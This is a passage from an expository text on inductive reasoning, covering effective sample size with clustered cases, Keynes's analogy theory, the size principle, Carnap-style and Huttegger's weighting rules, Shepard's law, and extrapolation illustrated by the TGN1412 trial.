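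The variance of the total score is the sum of the variances of the N eggs and the covariances between them. The variances add up to Nσ². Each egg also has m − 1 companions from its own farm, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ², which adds N(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average score:

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/N.

The average of n independent eggs has variance σ²/n. The *effective number of cases* is the n that makes these two variances equal:

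N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If she opens 100 eggs, 20 from each of five farms, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 100/10.5, or about 9.5. Opening more eggs from the same farms hardly helps:

| Eggs from each of five farms | Total eggs | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.99 |

With a fixed number of farms, the effective number cannot exceed the number of farms divided by ρ, which here is 5/0.5 = 10. One egg from each of ten farms therefore gives a larger effective number than 5,000 eggs from five.

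In the hierarchical model, the correlation ρ equals 1/(α + 1), so groups with a small α have a high correlation. That is why one case can be enough to judge its own group, while further cases from that group add almost no information about other groups.

The same people can also count as different numbers of independent cases, depending on the property. Kemp and colleagues' 20 tribes had 400 observed members in all. Each tribe was uniform in skin colour, so ρ was 1, and the 400 members counted as only 20 cases for estimating how common brown skin is across tribes. For obesity, ρ was about 1/15, and the same number of people counted as about 176 cases.

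The target class matters as well. If the buyer will only ever buy from these five farms, she does not need to know how other farms differ from them, and the limit of 10 does not apply.

Ignoring the groups can make a record without exceptions look like much stronger evidence than it is. If 100 eggs from five farms are all fresh, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of stale eggs. But if eggs from the same farm are always all fresh or all stale, the buyer has seen only five independent cases, and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), is 45%.

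### Estimating the variation between groups

To use the formula, the buyer needs a value for ρ, which she can estimate from her own eggs if she opened at least two from each farm. The farms' averages will differ partly because the farms differ and partly because she opened only a few eggs from each, so she has to subtract the second part.

Suppose the five farms had 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 fresh eggs out of 20. The shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and their sample variance is 0.1. The average variance between eggs within a farm is about 0.168. Averages of 20 eggs would therefore have a variance of 0.168/20, or about 0.008, even if all the farms were the same. Subtracting this from 0.1 leaves 0.092 for real differences between farms. As a share of the total variance, this gives

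ρ = 0.092/(0.092 + 0.168), or about 0.35.

Her 100 eggs are then worth about 13 independent ones.

The trouble is that the 0.1 comes from only five numbers. With three or four farms, the estimate is even less reliable, however many eggs she opens at each. If farms' true averages follow a bell curve and she has measured each one perfectly, standard theory gives these 95% intervals for the real standard deviation between farms:

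| Number of farms | Lowest plausible value | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × the estimate | 6.3 × the estimate |
| 4 | 0.57 × the estimate | 3.7 × the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × the estimate | 2.9 × the estimate |
| 20 | 0.76 × the estimate | 1.5 × the estimate |

Three farms can easily look alike by chance. In about 22% of samples of three, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true one. With 20 farms, this happens in less than one in a thousand samples. A buyer who has visited three similar farms therefore has very weak evidence that all farms are similar.

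The hierarchical model has the same difficulty. With only two or three groups, its conclusions about α stay close to the prior, so the choice of prior matters a great deal. The buyer can choose a better prior by using other evidence, such as how much farms differed in previous years or how much they differ in other perishable goods.

If every egg was fresh, the scores do not vary, so she cannot estimate a correlation from them and will need outside evidence anyway. If she has none, she can still calculate the effective number for a range of correlations. Her 100 eggs from five farms count as about 34 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and between five and six if it is 0.9.

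## Choosing which cases to examine

Hume thought that people come to trust the taste of eggs only after a long course of uniform trials. In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) replied that the trials should have been less uniform. If Hume had tasted eggs from different places and at different times of year, he might have found bad ones that looked like the good ones.

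Keynes agreed that if a hundred eggs were no different from the first, they would support a generalisation no more than the first did. But new cases nearly always differ from old ones in some way, and each difference leaves one fewer shared property that might explain the result. If every good egg so far came from January, the cold may have kept them good. One good egg in June would show that the cold isn't necessary, which another hundred from January could not do.

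### Positive and negative analogy

Keynes used *positive analogy* for the properties that all the examined cases share, and *negative analogy* for the properties that some have and others lack. The generalisation "All eggs are good to eat" mentions only two shared properties, being an egg and being good to eat. Any other property the examined eggs share might also be necessary for an egg to be good. Examining a good egg that lacks one of these other properties moves that property from the positive analogy to the negative.

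We can also make a generalisation more probable by claiming less. We can add conditions, for example by restricting it to eggs laid this week, or we can predict less about the cases it covers. Keynes noticed that Hume had kept his conclusion narrow by predicting only how the eggs would taste, not how well they would nourish him.

Mill wrote that cases differing only in ways known not to matter add no evidence. Keynes objected that we seldom know our cases that well. A new egg may differ from those already examined in some way nobody recorded, so it deserves a little weight even if it looks the same. He therefore accepted that more cases help when we know little about them, but called counting "a last resort" in an advanced science.

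He also proved a small result that shows which new cases are worth most. Let p be the probability that a generalisation is true, and let y be the probability, before we look, that the next case will be favourable. If the generalisation is true, the case is certain to be favourable. So by Bayes' rule, a favourable case raises the probability of the generalisation to

p/y.

Suppose the egg buyer is 50% confident that every egg in the warehouse is fresh. She is 95% sure that the egg next to the ones she has tried is fresh, so finding it fresh raises her confidence that they all are to only 53%. She is just 60% sure about an egg from beside the boiler, so finding that one fresh would raise her confidence to 83%. If she were already certain that an egg was fresh, checking it would not change her confidence.

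By the formula, the best case to examine is the one most likely to be an exception, if there are any exceptions. This may not be the case that differs most from the others. For example, an egg might have a different stamp on its shell, but nobody thinks the stamp affects freshness.

### Sixteen candidates

A jam-maker's last fifty batches have all set. They share sixteen properties that might matter, such as lemon juice, a copper pan and a slow boil. Suppose exactly one of these is necessary for the jam to set and the other fifteen make no difference.

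She makes a batch that lacks eight of the sixteen properties. If it sets, the necessary property is among the eight she kept; if not, it is among the eight she left out. She then restores everything else and leaves out four of the eight remaining candidates, then two of the remaining four, then one of the last two. After four batches she knows which property is necessary. However many more batches she made in the usual way, all sixteen candidates would remain.

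Each batch halves the list, so she could find the one necessary property among 1,048,576 candidates in 20 batches. Leaving out one property at a time, as in the method of difference, could take up to 15 batches for a list of sixteen, and would take 8.4 on average.

Someone who can only collect cases, not make them, has to rely on luck for variety. Suppose he collects jars of set jam that other people made, and each unnecessary property is independently missing from half of them. Nine jars give him a better than 95% chance that the necessary property is the only candidate they all share. If each unnecessary property is missing from only one jar in ten, he needs 54 jars. Collecting more cases can therefore make up for not choosing them, but the number needed depends on how much the cases vary.

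### When causes combine or chance intervenes

The halving method can go wrong if more than one property matters. Suppose the lemon juice and the slow boil are both necessary. After four batches, the jam-maker will have found one of them and will wrongly conclude that the other makes no difference. She can catch this mistake by making a fifth batch that keeps the property she found and leaves out the other fifteen, because that batch will not set.

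Now suppose either lemon juice or green apples would be enough. If her first batch has the apples but no lemon juice, it sets, and she crosses lemon juice off the list. If she puts the lemon juice back in later batches, they all set too, whatever else she leaves out. She ends up with the one candidate she never left out, which may be the copper pan.

Results can also be wrong by chance. If one result in ten is wrong, the probability that all four are right is only 66%, and a single wrong one sends her to the wrong half of the list. If she makes each batch three times and goes by the majority, the probability rises to 89%, but she has to make twelve batches instead of four. Identical cases are useful here because they show how far she can trust each result.

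In the worst case, each of the 65,536 combinations of the sixteen properties would behave in its own way, and testing one would reveal nothing about any other. Keynes thought scientists assume instead that each cause has its own separate effect, which stays the same when other causes change, although the total effect may be very different. He called this assumption the "atomic character of natural law".

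### Limited independent variety

The jam-maker could finish her search because her list was finite. But her batches also share endless other properties, such as having been made on a Tuesday or within a mile of a church. If any of infinitely many properties could be the necessary one, halving the list would never leave a single candidate.

Keynes therefore proposed a principle of *limited independent variety*: the properties of the things we generalise about, however numerous, fall into a finite number of groups, and the properties in each group always occur together because they have the same underlying source. If this is true, there is some positive probability that two properties found together belong to the same group. Further cases can then raise that probability, which they could not do if it started at zero, as the probability of a universal law does under Laplace's rule.

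The principle is not quite enough for a universal conclusion. A property may have one source in some things and a different source in others, so what goes with it in the cases we examined may be missing elsewhere. Keynes therefore needed a further assumption, that there is always some chance that the property has only one source. He did not know what could justify this assumption, and suggested that we should perhaps conclude only that any given case will probably have the projected property.

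The principle of limited independent variety itself needs support, and Keynes thought that experience could provide some. The principle leads us to expect repetition, and the world has shown a great deal of it. Experience can therefore raise the principle's probability without circularity, as long as that probability was above zero to begin with. But the starting probability cannot come from experience. Keynes suggested that we perceive directly that the principle applies to some kinds of object, but admitted that he had not given "any perfectly adequate reason" for accepting his theory.

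Keynes took a similar view of the fact that all our cases are in the past. They share this property however varied they are, and grue depends on a similar property. He held that we judge mere position in time to be irrelevant. Most people would agree, but he described this judgement without justifying it.

His principle therefore does not answer Hume. In practice, though, the jam-maker needs only a list of everything that matters to jam, not a principle that holds for the whole of nature. If a batch with all sixteen properties fails to set, and keeps failing when she repeats it, she can tell that her list is missing something that matters.

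### Whether people look for variety

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues asked students to compare pairs of arguments about unfamiliar biological properties. Both arguments in one pair concluded that all mammals have a certain property. Most of the students thought the conclusion was better supported if hippopotamuses and hamsters had the property than if hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses did.

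Osherson and colleagues explained such judgements with their *similarity-coverage model*, in which the strength of an argument is

w × similarity + (1 − w) × coverage,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. *Similarity* is how much the animal in the conclusion resembles the closest of the observed animals. To find the *coverage*, we take the smallest familiar class that includes every animal mentioned, score each member of that class by its similarity to the closest observed animal, and average the scores. When the conclusion is about the whole class, the two terms are equal, so only coverage matters.

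With some invented similarities, and only six mammals, the calculation looks like this:

| Mammal | Similarity to hippos | Similarity to rhinos | Similarity to hamsters | Best score from hippos and rhinos | Best score from hippos and hamsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhino | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hamster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mouse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
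| Cow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Average (coverage)** | | | | **0.50** | **0.77** |

The model also predicts a mistake that people make. Most students thought there was better evidence that all birds have a property when crows and peacocks have it than when crows, peacocks and rabbits do. Adding rabbits widens the smallest class containing all the species from birds to animals, which the three species cover poorly. But a rabbit with the property is no evidence that some birds lack it. The model therefore describes how people judge arguments but does not show that they judge them well.

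Not everyone prefers varied evidence. According to Heit's list of established findings, the evidence for this preference in children is mixed, and too much diversity may not help even with adults. In 1997, Alejandro López and colleagues reported that Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala, who know the local mammals well, did not prefer diverse mammals as evidence, although American students did. The villagers often reasoned about ecology instead, such as how one animal could catch a disease from another. In 2000, Julia Proffitt and colleagues found that American tree experts reasoned about tree diseases in much the same way.

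These people were not necessarily ignoring useful evidence. Students who know nothing about a property can only go by overall similarity, but an expert may know which differences affect the spread of a disease. Douglas Medin and colleagues made a related point in 2003. Polar bears and penguins are less alike than polar bears and antelopes, but they can be worse evidence about animals in general because both live in the cold. Keynes would have agreed, since living in the cold might explain another property that the two animals share.

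### How the cases were found

A doctor in a town of 10,000 people sees four patients with a new illness. All four work at a factory that employs 1,000 of the townspeople. Perhaps everyone in the town is at risk, or perhaps only the factory workers are.

Suppose first that her patients are a random sample of the people at risk. If only factory workers are at risk, all four patients were certain to work at the factory. If everyone is at risk, the probability that all four would work there was about (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Finding that all four do therefore raises the odds that only factory workers are at risk by a factor of about 10,000. Now suppose she found the four by testing people at the factory gate. They were then certain to be factory workers under either hypothesis, so the fact that they are doesn't change the odds.

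The first calculation is an example of what Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call the *size principle*. If someone draws an example at random from a class of K things, the probability of getting any particular one is 1/K. For n independent draws, with each example put back before the next, it is 1/Kⁿ. When two classes both contain all the examples, the evidence therefore favours the smaller one by a factor of

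(size of larger class / size of smaller class)ⁿ.

A class ten times smaller gains a factor of 10 from one example, 1,000 from three and 10ⁿ from n.

According to Keynes, further cases that are just like the first add no support to a wide generalisation. Under the size principle, if the cases are drawn at random from everything that has the property, their similarity is evidence against the wide generalisation.

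### Learning a word from three examples

Someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Suppose a learner first thinks "dogs" is 50 times as likely as "Dalmatians", and there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians. One Dalmatian reduces the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of "dogs". After three, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatians", although no example has ruled out "dogs".

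Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this. They showed 22 adults photographs of one or three examples of a new word and asked them to pick out the other things it applied to from 24 pictures. They also ran a version with toys for 36 children aged three and four, in which the experimenter held up ten objects and asked about each. The animals were only one of three sets, and the percentages are averages that include similar sets of vegetables and vehicles:

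| Examples | Adults who extended the word to other dogs | Adults, to other animals | Children, to other dogs | Children, to other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Seeing two more dogs of the same breed made both groups much less willing to apply the word to other dogs. The experimenter named the single object three times and each of the three objects once, so the number of times the children heard the word does not explain the difference.

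But in 2011 John Spencer and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people saw the three examples one after another instead of together. In 2018 Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments on 600 people and reproduced both results, but they traced the difference to whether people did the one-example or the three-example trials first. The effect seems to be real, but it depends partly on what people think the experimenter is trying to tell them.

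The size principle applies only if the examples were drawn from the class. Suppose the learner picks three Dalmatians himself and asks whether each is a fep. The answer would be yes whether the word means "Dalmatians" or "dogs", so the three answers do not favour either meaning. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and children restricted a new word to very similar objects when a teacher who knew its meaning had chosen the examples, but not when they had chosen the examples themselves.

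How strongly people prefer varied evidence also depends on how they think it was chosen. In 2019 Brett Hayes and colleagues told some participants that a helpful person had selected the animals, and told others that the animals had been picked at random. The first group strongly preferred diverse animals, and the second had a weaker preference. Most of the difference came from arguments based on similar animals, which the first group trusted less. This makes sense, because a helpful person who knew that all mammals have a property would be unlikely to pick two as similar as a hippopotamus and a rhinoceros.

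### Patterns in small numbers

Keynes discusses two lists of numbers given by Jevons. The numbers 5, 15, 35, 45, 65 and 95 all end in five and are all divisible by five. The numbers 7, 17, 37, 47, 67 and 97 all end in seven and are all prime. Every number ending in five is divisible by five, but some numbers ending in seven are not prime, such as 27, which is 3 × 9. Keynes argued that if the two lists are equally good evidence, the two generalisations have equal support, even though the second is false.

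Jevons was right that evidence can mislead without being bad evidence. But anyone who asked how he found the second list would trust it less, because it contains every prime below 100 that ends in seven and omits 27, 57, 77 and 87, the other numbers in that range that end in seven, which are not prime.

Someone who checks every number in order, as with n² + n + 41, still gets a biased sample, because they check only small numbers. Fermat believed that 2^(2ᵃ) + 1 is prime for every whole number a. The values for a = 0 to 4 are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime, but the next value is 4,294,967,297, which equals 641 × 6,700,417. The mathematician Richard Guy collected many such patterns in *The Strong Law of Small Numbers* (1988) and explained them by saying that "there aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them."

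Some patterns hold for much longer before they fail. The mathematician George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that if we count from 1 to any larger whole number, at least half of the numbers counted will have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three.) This is true up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number. In Keynes's terms, being small was part of the positive analogy throughout, because all the numbers up to that point shared it.

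A one-sided sample can still be good evidence if it comes from the side where exceptions are most likely. Goldbach's conjecture is probably an example. Larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways. There are two ways for 10, six for 100 and 28 for 1,000. An exception would therefore be most likely among the smaller numbers, which mathematicians have already checked. This is why the checked cases support Goldbach's conjecture better than a similar run supported Pólya's, though they don't prove it.

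## Judging a new case that shares only some of the properties

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" produced in laboratories. For example, both move swiftly in a crooked line, travel through metals, melt them, kill animals and leave a smell of sulphur. Pointed metal rods attract the fluid in the laboratory, but nobody knew whether they attract lightning. Franklin thought they probably did, since the two agreed in everything he could compare, and he proposed an experiment. In 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a thundercloud with a pointed rod.

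One way to judge an inference like Franklin's, from many laboratory sparks to lightning, is to count likenesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, a further property of one has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the other, provided we know both things well. But as with the swans and the duckling, the count depends on which properties we choose. People arguing for an analogy also tend to look harder for likenesses than for differences.

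### Hesse's account of analogy

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse compared the known likenesses with the known differences, as Keynes had, but she also required a causal link in the observed case between the likenesses and the property being inferred. The argument fails if the new case is known to lack something essential to that link.

In a passage that Norton quotes, Hesse asks whether the presence of people on the earth is evidence of people on the moon. She says the argument would be stronger for Venus, because Venus is more like the earth. But if one of the moon's differences from the earth tends to prevent people from living there, the argument for people on the moon is "weak or invalid".

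Hesse's conditions exclude some good arguments. She required a causal link between the properties, but Franklin knew only that his twelve likenesses and the attraction to points went together in the laboratory. She also required some observable likeness beyond obeying the same mathematics. But in 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley correctly suggested that the force between electric charges falls off with the square of the distance, as gravity does. His reason was that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell.

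Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume, and it does. A box has a third dimension, which is an essential difference for many purposes but doesn't make this conclusion false.

### Bartha's test

In 2010, Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two more flexible ones. First, the person making the argument has to state how the likenesses and the projected property are connected in the observed case. The connection may be a cause, a statistical correlation, an explanation or a mathematical proof. Second, the same connection must have some prospect of holding in the new case, so nothing known about that case can rule it out. To judge the argument about boxes, we would check whether everything the proof for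 rectangles relies on has a counterpart in three dimensions.

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria depend on ambiguous notions such as "relevant" and "critical". Norton likewise complains that the criteria still rely on intuition at crucial moments. Bartha replies that he never meant to provide a logic. He imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic, and his conditions give them something definite to argue about. That seems a fair defence, but it means two careful people can apply his test and disagree.

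### Mountains on the moon and the lines of hydrogen

In 1610, Galileo watched through his telescope as sunlight advanced across the moon. Bright points appeared in the dark ahead of the edge of the light, grew, and joined it. On earth the rising sun lights mountain peaks before the plains below, so he concluded that the moon has mountains.

His argument passes both tests. The causal link is that sunlight travels in straight lines and reaches high ground first. He himself suggested the most worrying difference, that a substance denser than the surrounding ether might cover the moon. If it bent light strongly enough, the bright points could have been something like mirages, so he had to assume that it did not.

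Galileo could also calculate the height of the moon's mountains. Some sunlit peaks stood in the dark part of the moon, a twentieth of its diameter from the edge of the sunlit part. If the moon's radius is 1,000 miles, which was about Galileo's figure, a ray that grazes the surface at that edge travels another 100 miles to the peak. By Pythagoras's theorem, the peak is √(1,000² + 100²) miles from the moon's centre, so its height is about 5 miles. Galileo cautiously put it at more than four.

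Norton points out that the inference depends very little on the likeness between the earth and the moon. Galileo could as well have compared the moon to someone turning towards a lantern, which lights the tip of the nose first. The moon also has large dark depressions that look like seas, but they contain no water. The earth and the moon are equally alike whether we infer high ground from light or water from dark depressions, but the links differ. Straight rays always reach high ground first, whereas a low, dark area may be dry.

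Bartha gives a nineteenth-century example of an analogy that failed. Glowing hydrogen gives off light at only a few separate frequencies, called spectral lines. A vibrating string also produces separate frequencies, which are whole-number multiples of the lowest one. George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney suggested that atoms might vibrate in a similar way, and physicists began to look for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of these lines.

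In 1871 Stoney found that three of hydrogen's four visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. The remaining line is at 30.24 on the same scale. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that fits all four, with frequencies proportional to 1/4 − 1/n² for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Multiplying these by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32, so Stoney's whole numbers came from this formula and not from harmonics like those of a vibrating string. Quantum theory later explained the lines by electrons moving between energy levels.

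This argument also passes both tests. Vibration does cause the separate frequencies of a string, and nothing known at the time showed that atoms could not vibrate in the same way. Bartha accepts that the argument was plausible, but he says Galileo's knowledge of optics supported his link independently, while only the analogy suggested that atoms behave like tuning forks. An argument that passes the tests therefore deserves investigation, but we need separate evidence for the link before we rely on the conclusion.

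### Why Carnap's formula cannot express partial likeness

Hesse and Bartha do not say how probable an analogy makes its conclusion. Carnap's formula gives probabilities, but it cannot give partial weight to a case that shares only some of the properties. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, traces this limitation to Johnson's assumption that the probability of an outcome does not depend on which other outcomes have occurred.

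Suppose a chemist knows that 20 samples of rhodium conduct electricity and wants to predict whether platinum, a similar metal, does too. She distinguishes four outcomes: conducting platinum, non-conducting platinum, conducting rhodium and non-conducting rhodium. If they start out equally likely and α is 4, the probability that the next sample is conducting platinum is

(4 × 1/4 + 0)/(4 + 20) = 1/24.

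Non-conducting platinum also gets 1/24. So if the next sample is platinum, the probability that it conducts is still 50%, unchanged by the rhodium samples. She could instead ignore the difference between the metals and record only whether each sample conducts. With α = 2 and a starting probability of 1/2, the probability that the platinum conducts is then 21/22, the same as if all 20 samples had been platinum.

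In 1981 Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed intermediate rules that also count cases of similar outcomes when setting an outcome's probability. Spohn, in *Analogy and Inductive Logic*, objected that these rules give up too much. Under these rules, the order of the cases can affect the probabilities, seeing an outcome need not make it more likely next time, and predictions need not approach the long-run frequency.

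Brian Skyrms (1993) instead kept the cases exchangeable and averaged several of Carnap's rules with different starting expectations. For example, a win for one number on a wheel of fortune can then also raise the probability of its neighbours. Jan-Willem Romeijn (2006) developed a similar model for cases described by two sets of properties, such as kind of metal and conductivity. In these models, the likeness affects early predictions but matters less as direct evidence accumulates.

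### Counting an old case as a fraction of a new one

Huttegger's own rule makes the discount explicit. Suppose k₁ of n₁ cases of the new type were favourable, and so were k₂ of n₂ cases of an older, partly similar type. The probability that the next case of the new type is favourable is

(k₁ + wk₂ + αb)/(n₁ + wn₂ + α),

where w is the weight of one old case (Huttegger writes β). If w is 0, the old cases count for nothing, and if w is 1, they count in full.

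Suppose the egg buyer has opened many hens' eggs from a farm, all good, and is now considering its ducks' eggs. With b = 0.5 and α = 2, she needs 18 good ducks' eggs to be 95% confident that the next will be good. If she has only hens' eggs to go on, the number depends on w:

| Weight of a hen's egg (w) | Probability that the first duck's egg is good, after 20 good hens' eggs | Good hens' eggs needed for 95% |
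|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 180 |
| 0.01 | 55% | 1,800 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

At w = 0.1, one duck's egg counts as much as ten hens' eggs. If she can get a few ducks' eggs, opening those will usually be easier.

Huttegger derives the rule from explicit assumptions. There must be at least three possible outcomes, such as good, doubtful and bad. The probability of each outcome may depend only on how often it has occurred in each type and how many cases of each type have been observed. Knowing which types will come up later must not affect the prediction for the next case. He also assumes that a case of the same type is always at least as informative as a case of another type, which keeps w from exceeding 1.

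None of these assumptions determines which similarities matter. The buyer has to decide that the species matters and that the colour of the shell, for example, does not. The rule then counts every hen's egg equally, whether it came from the pen next to the ducks or the far side of the farm.

The rule also gives weight to the old cases no matter how many new ones the buyer observes. Suppose 90% of the hens' eggs are good but only half of the ducks' eggs are, and she keeps opening equal numbers of each. At w = 0.1, her probability that the next duck's egg is good settles at (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9)/1.1, or about 54%, even after a million ducks' eggs. Huttegger defends this for types that continue to depend on each other, perhaps through a common cause. For these eggs it is a mistake, and a model like Skyrms's would be better.

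### Shepard's law

Psychologists have measured how far people and animals extend a result to things that are only partly similar. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that if one thing has some consequence, the probability of expecting the same from another at distance d is

e^(−d/μ),

where μ is a constant that sets the scale. It is 37% at a distance of μ, 14% at 2μ and 5% at 3μ. The distance is psychological, meaning how different the two things seem to whoever is judging them. Shepard stressed that we do not generalise because we can't tell the two apart, but because we think they probably belong to a set of things with the same consequence.

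He derived the law from that idea. Suppose a bird has eaten one berry and found it sweet. Berry colours lie along a line, and the sweet ones occupy one unbroken stretch of it, but the bird does not know where the stretch begins or how long it is.

If all positions are equally likely, then of the stretches of a given length s that contain the berry it ate, a share 1 − d/s also contain a second berry at distance d, provided s is greater than d. Shorter stretches cannot contain both.

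Now suppose that short stretches are more common than long ones, with probability density e^(−s/μ)/μ. A long stretch is more likely to contain the first berry, in proportion to its length, so after the bird has eaten that berry the density becomes s × e^(−s/μ)/μ². Averaging over all the lengths gives the probability that the second berry is sweet:

∫ (1 − d/s) × s × e^(−s/μ)/μ² ds = e^(−d/μ),

where the integral runs from d to infinity.

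The curve depends on how long the stretches are assumed to be. If every stretch had the same length L, the probability would fall in a straight line, 1 − d/L. Shepard found that several other assumptions gave curves close to an exponential, and data from people and pigeons fitted well. But he had to estimate the distances from the same responses that the law describes. His method assumed only that nearer things produce more generalisation, so the exponential shape was a real finding. However, a physical difference between two new things is not enough to predict how far anyone will generalise.

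The law also covers only generalising from a single known example. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee found large differences between people on simple tasks with several examples. Some treated the examples as drawn from the category, which makes a narrow category more likely, as three Dalmatians did for "fep". Others took the examples to show only that those items belong to the category. Most people were between the two.

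The law also does not show that people are right to generalise this way. For example, a death cap can look very like an edible mushroom, so poisonous mushrooms do not form one continuous range of appearances.

Shepard's e^(−d/μ) behaves differently from the weight w, so one can't simply replace the other. If the bird eats a hundred more sweet berries of the same colour as the first, they rule out no stretch of colours that contained the first one. Its confidence about the second colour therefore stays at e^(−d/μ), provided the bird simply came across the berries. Under Huttegger's rule, the same berries would steadily raise that confidence.

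### What could justify a weight

The buyer could work out w by asking how much a single good hen's egg would change her expectations about ducks' eggs. If α = 2 and the egg would raise her expectation from 50% to 52.4%, then w is 0.1. This makes her consistent, but it gives no reason to think 0.1 is right.

Past experience can provide a reason. Suppose she has switched from one kind of egg to another many times, always after 20 good eggs of the old kind, and the first egg of the new kind was good 75% of the time. Setting (1 + 20w)/(2 + 20w) equal to 0.75 gives w = 0.1. This estimate depends on which past switches she chooses. Switches from brown hens' eggs to white ones may be little help in judging a switch from hens' eggs to ducks' eggs.

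The same records can show whether a constant weight makes sense. If w is 0.1, the first new egg should have been good about 95% of the time when she had 180 old ones to judge from. If it was still good only 75% of the time, the extra 160 eggs made no difference, and no single value of w fits both results.

Navarro and colleagues also discount observations because the cases are related. They count n observations as θn independent ones, where θ is between 0 and 1. Four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, might count as only one or two observations of how strong beer is.

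Their θ corrects for similarities among the old cases, and w corrects for differences between those cases and the new one. The buyer may need both. If her 180 hens' eggs came from so few hens that they count as only 20 independent ones, a weight of 0.1 makes them count as about two ducks' eggs, and her confidence falls from 95% to 75%.

### When one difference blocks the inference

A candle cannot burn on the moon, because it needs oxygen and the moon has no air. But suppose someone estimates the probability that it would from a million candles that have burned on earth, giving each a weight of only 0.001 because the moon is so different. The million candles then count as 1,000, and with b = 0.5 and α = 2 the probability is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. A smaller weight does not solve the problem, because enough candles would make up for any weight above zero.

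Discounting the old cases is reasonable when each provides a little independent evidence about the new one, but not when all the doubt comes from one way in which they all differ from it. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that this difference prevents the result, they should be at most 70% confident that the new case will show it, however many old cases they have.

A similarity can also make the conclusion less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing now but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold tends to prevent it.

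Courts also treat some differences as decisive. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. She had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Other similarities between his case and the ginger beer case could not outweigh that difference.

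If the doubt comes from a single difference, the best case to examine is one that has that difference. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a new compound similar in structure to morphine, made mice curl their tails into an S shape. Only morphine was known to do this, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. Testing more mice could not have shown whether it would work in people. Researchers tested it on rats, rabbits and dogs, then on humans, and found that it was an effective painkiller.

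## Applying a result to a population that was not sampled

Expecting meperidine to work in people because it had worked in animals was an *extrapolation*, an inference from a studied population to one that nobody has sampled. Researchers usually defend an extrapolation by pointing to something the two populations share, but the result may not hold in the second population even if they do share it.

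### A dose that monkeys tolerated

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received infusions of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat rheumatoid arthritis and a form of lymphoma. The antibody attaches to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and makes those cells multiply. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram weekly for four weeks. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose.

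They began to fall ill within minutes. Their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, and several of their organs began to fail. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, all six were in intensive care within 16 hours, and all survived.

TeGenero had good reason to test the antibody in monkeys. The antibody binds poorly to the CD28 receptor of rodents, but binds to that of rhesus and cynomolgus monkeys about as well as to ours. The company assumed that animals with the same receptor would respond to the antibody in the same way.

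After the trial, some scientists suspected that the monkey and human receptors differed, and two of them reported differences of up to 4%. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* describes a direct check on 14 rhesus and 11 cynomolgus monkeys, which found that the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical to the human one in all 25. So the monkeys shared the property that TeGenero had relied on, but that property does not determine the response.

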